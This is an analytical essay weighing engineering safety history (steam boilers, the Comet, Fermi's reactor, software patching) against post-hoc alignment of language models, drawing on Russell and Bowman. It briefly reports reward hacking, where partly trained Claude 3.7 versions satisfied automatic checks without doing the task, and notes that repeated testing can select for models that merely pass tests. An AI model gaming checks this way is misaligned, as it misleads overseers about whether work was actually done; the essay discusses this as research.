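# Why engineering analogies against post-hoc safety may fail for trained neural networks

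## The engineering argument and the three objections to it

Engineers can make a machine safe by design, choosing a structure that excludes or limits dangerous behaviour before anyone builds it, or post hoc, by testing, correcting and adding safeguards after it is built. Real industries mix the two. In artificial intelligence the choice comes up mainly over alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The companies that build the most capable language models do most of their alignment work on a model that already has most of its abilities, and some critics think this order is wrong. They often argue that nobody builds a passenger aircraft or a nuclear reactor and only then works out how to make it safe, so nobody should build advanced AI that way. Defenders of the practice reply that a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training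 on examples instead of from instructions a programmer wrote, is too unlike an aircraft for the comparison to be a strong argument.

Stuart Russell makes a compact version of the critics' case in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk on AI safety to other researchers. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He thinks the common phrase "making AI safe" is a conceptual trap. People who use it assume that AI systems arrive and the safety community must then deal with them, as if an alien spaceship had landed and somebody had to make its contents safe for humanity. He wants instead to make safe AI, meaning systems that are safe by construction, so that builders who did their job right would not need to test them. He said the field now reminds him of "avant-garde cookery theater", and that making safe AI would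 require everyone who builds AI to have the habits of people who build aircraft and nuclear plants.

Russell does not believe that more careful work on today's language models would make them safe. He would build AI systems with other methods. One is to assemble them from components that engineers understand, joined in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole system as they analyse a power plant. Another is the "formal oracle", a system that only chooses the next mathematically correct step in a proof. He admitted that his main line of research (machines that serve human interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are) was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

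Russell illustrated the point about methods with a parable. Suppose the aviation industry had bred larger and larger birds until some could carry passengers. The regulator declines to certify them because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress and get the rules removed. Russell says AI companies complain that they cannot make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, but that they cannot do so because of the technology they chose.

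At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that building capable systems first and adding safety later "just absolutely doesn't work", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million per year, while engineers at AI companies had told him they put the chance of catastrophe at 60 or 70%, so the industry is off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. His figures give a factor of 6 or 7 million, which is still large, but they compare a required yearly limit with some engineers' guesses about the risk of the whole enterprise.

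### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. At each point the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve that prediction. Nobody enters facts or rules of reasoning. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting base model as, in effect, an extremely powerful auto-complete tool. It will continue harmful text, such as a blackmail letter, as readily as a recipe or a proof.

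Post-training then turns the base model into something the public can use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training shifts it towards the kind they preferred. Developers can also use another model to generate the comparisons, or fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Staff then run the model through standard evaluations, and some try to provoke it into bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. Finally, the company releases the model, usually with written standing instructions and some monitoring, and goes back to training when faults turn up.

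Most deliberate alignment work therefore starts at the second stage, on a model that is already very capable. Aydin and colleagues say that a model gets the overwhelming majority of its reasoning patterns from pretraining, along with whatever values are implicit in the text, and they compare what follows to "putting lipstick on a pig". That may be too harsh mechanically. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it is closer to rebuilding parts of the model than to adding something on top. A filter on the model's outputs is more clearly an addition.

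Nobody arrived at this order by comparing it with others and finding it best. Early models could do so little that researchers wanted above all to make them more powerful, Aydin and colleagues write, and when alignment became a pressing matter developers kept the training methods they had and added a stage at the end. So the fact that every large company works this way is poor evidence that it is the right way. (It is no evidence that the alternatives are better, either. Their own proposal, to put values into the training text from the first token, was a sketch when they published it.)

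### The case for building first and correcting

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a candid statement of the developers' side. Sam Bowman, who wrote the essay, works on alignment at the company, which makes the Claude models. The title refers to the bumpers along bowling gutters, which let a child who throws badly still hit some pins. Bowman wants developers to put up enough tests and safeguards to correct a badly aimed attempt at alignment before it does serious harm. The essay is about "early AGI", by which he means systems that match human experts in at least some important fields and are not far beyond them.

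His argument has four premises. First, ordinary attempts at alignment could plausibly fail. Second, existing techniques can probably succeed, at least under good conditions, even if nobody fully understands why. Third, theory is unlikely to advance fast enough to predict whether a given attempt will work. Fourth, if a system is misaligned enough to cause irrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal it in time. He concludes that developers should start from a base model, fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel. If they see a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Once the audits find no warning signs, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If a warning sign appears after release, they look for the cause again. If the attempts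 keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

In a small example from Bowman, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on programming tasks, where a model satisfies the automatic check without doing what the task was for. The company partly reduced it by adjusting the fine-tuning. Bowman also reported that, as of 2025, there were essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is real evidence, but it is biased in favor of testing, because a model whose misalignment escaped every test and had not yet done visible harm would not be counted.

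He is frank about the costs. A developer who takes this route "largely gives up" on confident, principled arguments for safety. Each trip round the loop also favours models that happen to pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. With a full set of excellent and varied tests, Bowman thinks it plausible that developers could go round thousands of times without much damage, while with only two or three tests a handful of rounds might be enough to spoil them. And for systems far better than people at reasoning he expects both halves of the plan, the aligning and the detecting, to start failing. (Whether trial and error is available at all when a single failure could be irreversible is a separate dispute.)

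Bowman makes the engineering comparison himself. He writes that understanding of alignment will probably look more like today's machine-learning engineering than today's aerospace engineering, and he calls this "humbling and disconcerting". He and Russell therefore agree that aerospace standards would be desirable. But Bowman thinks they are out of reach in the time available, and that with weak regulation and strong competition nobody can count on more time. Russell thinks a developer who cannot meet them should not be allowed to proceed. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says AI needs a barrier across the track, like the rules that stop a manufacturer from selling an aeroplane before it meets the safety requirements. Much of their disagreement is about politics, and facts about neural networks will not settle that part.

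### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the engineering argument goes like this:

1. In mature engineering, safety depends on decisions that designers take before anyone builds the system.
2. Adding safety to a system whose designers did not provide for it is costly or unreliable.
3. Advanced AI is like those systems in the relevant respects.
4. So developers should not build advanced AI first and align it afterwards.

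Premise 1 is a fair description of aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process. Designers work to a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough to check the system against it. They search for hazards methodically, for instance with a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. They reduce the risk with redundancy, physical containment and procedures. Then they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence includes test results, so Russell's ideal of a system that needs no testing goes well beyond what aircraft makers do.

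The premise also needs a qualification. Modern safety engineers hold that one can judge safety only in the context of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from older disasters for AI, illustrates this view with cars. The American car industry used to blame accidents on roads and drivers rather than vehicles, until Ralph Nader insisted on looking at vehicles in the conditions in which people drive them. On this view, design decisions matter a great deal, but they do not make anything safe regardless of how it is used.

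Premise 2, that late safety is costly or unreliable, rests on the engineering record. The usual example is early nuclear reactors, whose added safety devices generally worked until Chernobyl. The argument needs late safety to be unreliable, because a rich enough developer can pay for safety that is merely costly. It also needs a view of how much unreliability people should tolerate, which the premises don't supply. Russell gave his view in an interview with Sinha, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, when he asked whether anyone would tolerate a one in a million or even a one in a trillion probability of failure when the alternative is human extinction. Someone who expects failures to be limited and repairable will tolerate a much higher probability, and can accept premises 1 to 3 without accepting 4.

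Most of the criticism is aimed at premise 3. The "no blueprint" objection is that engineers can choose a reactor's design, but a trained model has nothing comparable. Developers train the model on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next token, and its behaviour results from the data and the scale of the training. As Lee and colleagues point out, they do not engineer it line by line to a full behavioural specification. If there is no design in which to include safety features, nobody knows how to "design it to be safe". Even researchers who want to do this have not settled what it means. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, treats it as an open question whether safety in a learned system should be a constraint (a condition the system has to satisfy), a loss term (a penalty in the quantity that training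 minimises) or a choice of architecture.

A second complaint against premise 3 is that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and they cannot design out a hazard that nobody foresaw. Lee and colleagues add that behaviour can change qualitatively with scale, with the wording of a prompt or with fine-tuning, and that some faults appear only in tests that resemble real deployment. They want developers to keep revising safety cases for AI as they learn more, not abandon them. This is still a post-hoc approach, though a stricter one than relying on tests alone.

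People who raise the patching objection reject premise 2 but don't dispute premise 3. Software companies have shipped faulty programs for decades and fixed known faults with patches, and much of the world relies on that software. Anyone who thinks AI is more like software than like a reactor may see nothing alarming in treating AI the same way.

Russell would grant much of what the critics of premise 3 say. The birds in his analogy have no blueprint either. In the interview with Sinha, he agreed that even a rule against a few obviously unacceptable behaviours would be very difficult to apply, because nobody understands how these systems work. He takes this as a reason to use a different technology. If the lack of a blueprint undermines the comparison with reactors, it removes only one reason to expect post-hoc safety to fail, and somebody still has to show that post-hoc safety works.

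### When an analogy is good evidence

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source, S, resembles a target, T, in certain known respects, and S has a further feature, Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In the engineering argument, S is aviation and nuclear power, T is advanced AI, and Q is that safety added late does not work well enough. The conclusion of such an argument is never certain. Easwaran's *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Paul Bartha's book on analogy, observes that people typically turn to analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and AI safety can reasonably be described as such a field.

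Counting similarities and differences doesn't show whether an analogy is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

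Bartha's test has two parts. The source must have a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the result being carried over, and there must be no critical difference between source and target, meaning that the target is not known to lack anything the connection depends on. Mary Hesse had earlier required the connection to be causal. Her example of a broken analogy is the comparison of heat to a flowing fluid, which physicists used to develop the theory of heat conduction. Heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is, and conservation was central to the theory they were borrowing from. Applying the test to the engineering argument means finding out what makes late safety fail in aircraft and reactors, and whether neural networks have that too.

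Late safety changes may fail in engineering for several reasons, which do not apply equally well to neural networks. Perhaps they fail because they are so expensive, since altering a finished reactor means tearing out concrete. This hardly applies to a model, because developers can copy it and restore earlier versions, although Bowman concedes that each restoration may discard a large part of an expensive training run. Perhaps they fail because an external safeguard does not reduce the hazard itself. Aydin and colleagues draw this lesson from Chernobyl, and it seems to apply to a filter on a model's outputs. Or perhaps early choices limit what later changes can achieve. Researchers can test experimentally whether this happens in a neural network.

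The test also rules out many commonly cited differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences listed in those works include that AI is intangible software, that it advances very fast and that private companies dominate it. Speed might matter, since it leaves less time for correction, but private ownership seems irrelevant to whether safety added late can work. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, as a source of concepts or as a warning. This seems right, but a warning is only a reason to investigate a danger, and premise 3 is a much stronger claim.

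The same two industries can also serve as models for adding safeguards. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, has written in *The Atlantic* that AI companies must copy the layers of safeguards in aviation and nuclear power. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his demand for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". That demand does not require the layers to come before training, and Bowman's bumpers are also redundant layers.

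Nuclear history also provides an argument against late safety work that doesn't involve reactors. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies got past some very tight security. He rejects plans to put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because key ideas would leak, rival teams would be close behind and there would be hardly any time left to do the work. This argument depends on leaks and rivalry, so it applies whether or not a neural network has a blueprint.

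## How safety by design and later repair have fared in engineering

The engineering argument starts from two claims about ordinary machines. The first is that safety depends on decisions designers make before anything is built, and the second is that safety added afterwards is expensive or unreliable. Repair logs, accident inquiries and lists of security flaws provide plenty of evidence on both claims, and they support the first better than the second.

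### Why late repair can be expensive

Late repair is usually said to be harder because people build other parts of a system to fit the ones that already exist, so anyone who changes one part has to change the others too. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, quote Steve McConnell, a writer on software practice, who said that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user manual.

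Other faults lie in the way the parts fit together. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, compares two computer systems designed to shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Ontario Hydro's had about 6,000 lines of very simple code, few enough that engineers could check it by mathematical methods as well as by testing. The one proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and it both ran the reactor and shut it down. This combination broke a long-standing rule of reactor design, that safety devices must be independent of the controls. Correcting individual lines of code would not make the two functions independent, because that requires dividing the system in two.

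Safeguards can also introduce faults. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for the other. All the software problems in flight testing came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Duplication protects well against parts that wear out at different times, but much less well against design mistakes.

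### Do faults cost far more to fix late?

In 1976 and 1981, Barry Boehm, a founder of software economics, published data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. His chart shows the cost of fixing a fault rising about a hundredfold between the first stage of a large project and delivery. The figure became famous among software engineers, but people who repeat it often leave out that his curve for small projects was much flatter.

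Menzies and colleagues looked for evidence that faults cost more to fix later in a project. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They found nine sources that used data from real projects, but the raw data for most of these were no longer available. One NASA report had listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from real projects. Several of the others were invented examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. The reports from real projects disagreed widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that, for large projects, fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

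They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University in which developers log their working time by the minute and record the stage where each fault arose and the stage where they removed it. The researchers grouped the faults by those two stages and tested whether faults that had waited longer took significantly more time to fix. The table gives some of the median times, in minutes per fault.

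| Stage where the fault arose | Fixed at that stage's own review | Fixed at unit test | Fixed at integration test | Fixed at system test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The only significant difference in the whole study was for faults from the planning stage. They took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 at unit test, a threefold rise and far less than a hundredfold one.

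The result is good evidence against a universal law, which is all the researchers claim. It is weaker evidence about post-hoc safety. The data stop at delivery, so they don't cover repairs to a product that customers already use. The researchers reply that the older studies also reported steep rises before delivery, which is a fair answer to those studies but leaves repairs after delivery unmeasured. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six or seven people and a median length of about two months. The teams had also chosen an unusually careful method, and they removed 44% of their faults before anyone wrote code. About a quarter of all fixes were to documentation.

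The measure of repair time is also rough. The researchers divided the total time a team spent on a review or test by the number of faults it found, so the figures combine time spent searching with time spent repairing. The paper's numbers don't always agree, either. It reports excluding projects with fewer than 30 faults, yet its summary of the 171 includes one with a single fault. I would not expect any of this to hide a hundredfold effect, but it could easily hide a smaller one.

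Medians may also be the wrong measure if the concern is rare, deep faults. Among requirements faults, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes to fix at the first review and at least 126 minutes at system test. The statistical test did not distinguish these groups, so the difference may be noise, but it is what one would expect if most late faults are easy to fix and a few involve the system's structure.

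Menzies and colleagues suggest that delay may still be very expensive for a system's basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, while the software for its lifts or radar displays can be changed cheaply as long as the connections between the parts are well defined. They also cite a missile-defence project with a million lines of code in which the cost of late repairs rose only slowly. Boehm attributed this to the team having dealt with the risks in the architecture first. If he was right, late repair was cheap partly because the early design was good, so the finding strengthens the first premise of the engineering argument even though it seems to weaken the second.

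Repair times also don't show whether a repair prevents the accident. That matters more for safety, and judging it requires looking at accidents.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. He opposed higher pressures because he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable, but after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. These were soon in wide use on American steamboats, where boilers exploded often. Engineers added safety valves to let steam out before the pressure became dangerous, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

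Leveson gives two reasons why the added devices failed. Nobody fully understood what went on inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century, so engineers were partly guessing at the causes they were guarding against. They also assumed that operators would be careful, but operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. In her account, accidents became much rarer only after scientific understanding improved and governments enforced standards. By 1905, boiler explosions were killing 14 people a year in Britain, which enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States.

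Economic historians have complicated this story. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated that explosions on the western rivers fell from 0.080 to 0.006 per million person-miles between 1825 and 1851, before any effective law. The number of explosions still rose, because travel grew about 36-fold. They attribute the falling rate to "plodding progress" by craftsmen, along with some better science.

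One of those improvements was the "doctor pump". On older boats, the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the hot metal weakened. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The doctor pump kept supplying water while the boat stood still. The men who adopted it knew from experience that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, but they did not know why. Engineers can sometimes repair a fault they cannot explain, if they have noticed the conditions in which it occurs.

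I think safety did improve before regulation, but less steadily than the explosion figures suggest. In the same data, the yearly death rate averaged about 0.29 per million person-miles in 1825–1834 and 0.09 in 1842–1851. However, two unusually deadly years raise the first average, which is 0.14 without them.

In 1838 Congress passed a law that required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should look for, and had boat owners pay them. Langlois and colleagues could detect no effect from it. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. After that law, the rate of explosions was about 65% lower than the researchers' model would otherwise predict, and the death rate averaged 0.03 in 1853–1860. Other changes around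 1850 may explain part of the drop. Still, a pressure test does not depend on any theory of explosions, and any boiler that fails does so while cold and full of water.

Judging post-hoc safety requires both histories. Late repair worked on boilers, but it took decades, and thousands of people died in the meantime. In the paper that IEEE PSES reprinted, Leveson contrasts Watt, who campaigned against high-pressure steam, with Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current too dangerous and began designing safety devices for it. She thought Thomson's approach more practical, provided the designs were simple, and did not conclude that society should have banned high-pressure steam.

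### Aeroplanes and the first reactor

People who think engineers learn safety by building often cite early aviation, in which pilots flew, crashed and changed their machines. In September 1908 a propeller on Orville Wright's aeroplane split during an army demonstration and caught a wire that braced the rudder. The crash killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge. The Wrights worked out the cause from the wreckage, came back the next year with a modified machine and passed the army's trials. Study on the ground would probably not have found every such fault. But the Wrights had also learned from ground tests. When their early gliders produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured many small wing shapes before building the next glider.

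The cycle later went wrong with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing everyone on board. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers considered every cause they could think of and made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed in March, and two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples.

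Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of roughly 3,000 flights, the cabin split from metal fatigue that began at the corner of an opening. None of the dozens of modifications had addressed this. Much like the boilermakers with their lead plugs, the engineers had worked hard and in good faith but repaired the wrong things. De Havilland had to redesign the fuselage.

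Enrico Fermi and his colleagues worked out how to control the first nuclear reactor before they started it in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, the power grows. The team first built about thirty piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a reaction, and measured how nearly each generation replaced itself. From those measurements they predicted the size at which the reaction would keep going. They also had control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they knew that a small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds late, which makes a barely self-sustaining reaction grow slowly enough for people to manage.

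On the day of the experiment, an assistant pulled out the last rod a little at a time. At each step Fermi predicted the new neutron count with a slide rule, and the team went on only when the measured count matched his prediction. The reactor ran at about half a watt before the team put the rods back.

Critics of post-hoc alignment have good reason to like this case, since Fermi had thought of the main danger and its remedy before the danger existed. But his foresight came from experiments on piles that could not run away, and from one measured quantity that he used to judge how far he was from the danger. Without that measurement, his idea of using control rods would have been no more than plausible.

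In September 1944, the first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within hours of reaching its operating level and shut itself down. The physicists soon worked out that the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons far more strongly than they had allowed for. Loading more fuel solved the problem, but this was possible only because engineers at DuPont, the company that built the plant, had insisted on about 2,000 fuel channels when the physicists' calculations called for 1,500. The engineers had not foreseen the xenon, but the margin they left for unknown errors made the later repair easy.

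### What patching has done for software security

Late repair has its longest record in software. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had small "tiger teams" try to break into its computer systems, and they nearly always succeeded. The manufacturer would fix the flaws one team found, and another team would find others. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, became a leading critic of this cycle, which came to be known as "penetrate and patch". The defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. And when a team fails to break in, that is weak evidence that the system is secure, since a better team might have succeeded.

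The critics wanted security built into a system's structure. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the Air Force recommended passing every request for data through a small core, simple enough for engineers to verify completely. Schell and Paul Karger reached a similar view in 1974 after finding serious holes in Multics, an operating system whose designers had taken more care over security than most. A few manufacturers later built systems this way, mostly for governments, but nearly everyone else bought software that needed patches.

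It was long unclear whether patching at least made that software safer. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose programmers are known for their attention to security. The study traced the security flaws reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions back to the version in which each first appeared, and found that 62% were already in the code when the period began. There was strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these old flaws fell over time, but the decline was slow. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the period began.

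So patching worked, but OpenBSD was close to a best case because its programmers read through old code looking for faults, which many companies do not do. The study could also count only reported flaws, and reports may fall because fewer flaws remain or because the remaining ones are harder to find.

Google combined repair with a change of design in Android, its operating system for phones. A large share of serious flaws in such software are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. The older languages C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them because its compiler rejects code that could commit them unless the programmer explicitly marks an exception. Around 2019, Google began to write more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code unchanged.

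In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50, even though most of the unsafe code was still there. Their explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as the code ages and people fix them. They estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If they are right, the policy that takes the least work is to make new code safe by design and keep repairing the old code, which neither side of the 1970s argument recommended.

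Findings from 2026 weakened the idea that old code is nearly free of flaws. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had at first withheld from general release, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. By that dating it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it for another two decades. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic has an interest in impressive results from its own model, but the maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws, so these were not false alarms.

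The same month, Mozilla said that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla took this as good news because defenders who can find nearly everything might at last get ahead of attackers, and that may be right. But it matters more for the argument about late repair that better searching revealed serious flaws that old, well-maintained programs had held all along. The decades without a report were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because they partly reflected the searchers' skill. Schell made much the same complaint about tiger teams.

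Patching a neural network may not work the way patching a program does, because a programmer can usually identify the faulty line of code.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

All these cases involved people and organizations as well as machines. Boiler operators overrode valves, an airline put the Comet back into service, and Google changed what its programmers were allowed to write. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School and his co-authors mainly argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers, incentives and regulators, as safety researchers have found in one industry after another. They see no reason why AI should be an exception and reject the idea that it is too new for traditional concepts of safety to apply.

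An accident can therefore happen even when no part has failed. The paper's example from aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. By the same reasoning, Kroll and his co-authors treat benchmarks, red-teaming and alignment training as work on one component. They consider this work necessary but argue that it cannot establish that a deployed system is safe.

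They also cite a program that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the design, specifically the choice of what to predict. Yet Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who discovered the fault, found that retraining the program to predict a mixture of health and cost removed 84% of the bias they had measured. A basic design mistake in a learned system can therefore be easy to correct once it is identified.

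The paper gives some support to both sides. It argues that removing a hazard from a design is better than controlling it afterwards, and it criticizes AI research for neglecting design at this level. Russell would agree. But it also argues that people can only improve safety, never solve it, so monitoring and repair continue for as long as the system is in use. On that view, Russell's ideal of a system safe by construction is a mistake if it means that safety work ends once the system is built. The paper also dismisses his larger worry, existential risk from hypothetical future AI, as a distraction from the ways in which real systems hurt people.

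Their evidence about organisations is strong. Companies that build AI have managers, deadlines and investors like other companies, so they are probably prone to the same failures as NASA or Boeing. The evidence is less relevant to whether engineers can choose the inner structure of a trained model as they choose the structure of a boiler, which is the most disputed part of the analogy.

### When later repair has worked

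Where later repair succeeded, people saw the failures, located the cause, and could check that the repair had worked, and the losses, however terrible, left somebody able to carry out the repair and try again. At least one of these four conditions was missing where later repair failed.

People can witness a failure without recognizing it. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer whose designers had removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave several patients massive overdoses. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, operators and regulators at first discounted the reports because they were too confident in the design. The manufacturer eventually added hardware safety devices, which were an old and well-understood remedy, but this was delayed because people did not believe anything needed fixing. Security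 flaws are even harder to notice, because an undiscovered flaw has no effect until somebody uses it.

Engineers can locate a cause without fully understanding it, as the doctor pump shows, but they must at least find something that reliably goes with the failure and that they can change. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used a federal grant to blow up boilers in a quarry. The experimenters disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Designing a safety device around that theory would have been wasted effort. The findings still spread slowly. Langlois and colleagues note that the Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and that boatmen were still confused about the causes of explosions a decade later.

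A test of a repair is useful only if it can show that the repair has failed. Pumping cold water into a boiler could do this, and so could testing the Comet's fuselage in a tank. The modifications made after the Elba crash had no such test before the airline flew passengers with them. In software, a single patch is often easy to check, because a programmer can run the attack again and see whether it still works. Checking that no other flaws remain is much harder, and no one has found a test that settles the question for old code.

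The last condition has the least to do with engineering skill. Steamboats killed thousands of people, but no single explosion could end steam travel or kill all the people who were learning to make it safer. In a paper reprinted by IEEE PSES, Leveson calls trial and error a time-tested but very slow way to gain engineering knowledge, and warns that with some computer-controlled systems even a few accidents may be disastrous. By 2004 she was arguing that engineers must put more effort into "preventing the first one" as systems become more destructive. She was writing about systems such as spacecraft and chemical plants, where the industry survives even a dreadful first accident. People who fear advanced AI doubt that a first accident with it would be survivable.

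## The objection that a learned model has no blueprint to make safe

The engineers who repaired steamboat boilers and the Comet airliner had drawings that showed how the parts fitted together, so they could choose a part to change even when they did not know why a machine had failed. Nobody has such a drawing of a language model, so many people reject the comparison with aircraft and reactors. They argue that because developers never designed the model's behaviour, they cannot remove dangerous behaviour by changing the design.

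### What developers choose and what training produces

Developers do make important decisions before training. They choose the architecture, meaning the kind of network, how many layers it has and how information passes between them. They also choose the data, the training objective and the amount of training.

A model's weights are billions of numbers set by training. Developers write neither these numbers nor the procedures they encode, such as the steps for adding two numbers or recognising an insult. The architecture does little to limit what a model learns, since the same network could learn to write recipes, blackmail letters or both, depending on its training. In its strongest form, the objection is that safety by design requires a structure that rules out dangerous behaviour, but the architecture developers choose rules out very little, and nobody chooses the weights that determine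 the rest.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and argues that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large network. He says engineers trust a machine because they have a theory that predicts its output for any input, and they run tests mainly to confirm that theory. A few sums are enough to test a pocket calculator because people know how calculators multiply. He then imagines a multiplier that looks up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, they show only that those 120 entries are right, because nothing connects one entry to another. He thinks a large neural network is in the same position. A full theory of it would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from the list is to run the network.

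This understates what tests can show. Suppose the 120 questions are a random sample of those that users will ask. If the multiplier gets a fraction *p* of such questions wrong, its chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)^120, which is below 5% once *p* is more than about 2.5%. If it passes them all, a tester can be fairly confident that fewer than one answer in forty is wrong, without any theory of the device. But tests help little with rare disasters. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* with the same confidence takes roughly 3/*p* tests without a failure, which is about three million tests for a rate of one in a million. Even that result no longer holds if users start asking different questions, or if somebody deliberately looks for the wrong entries.

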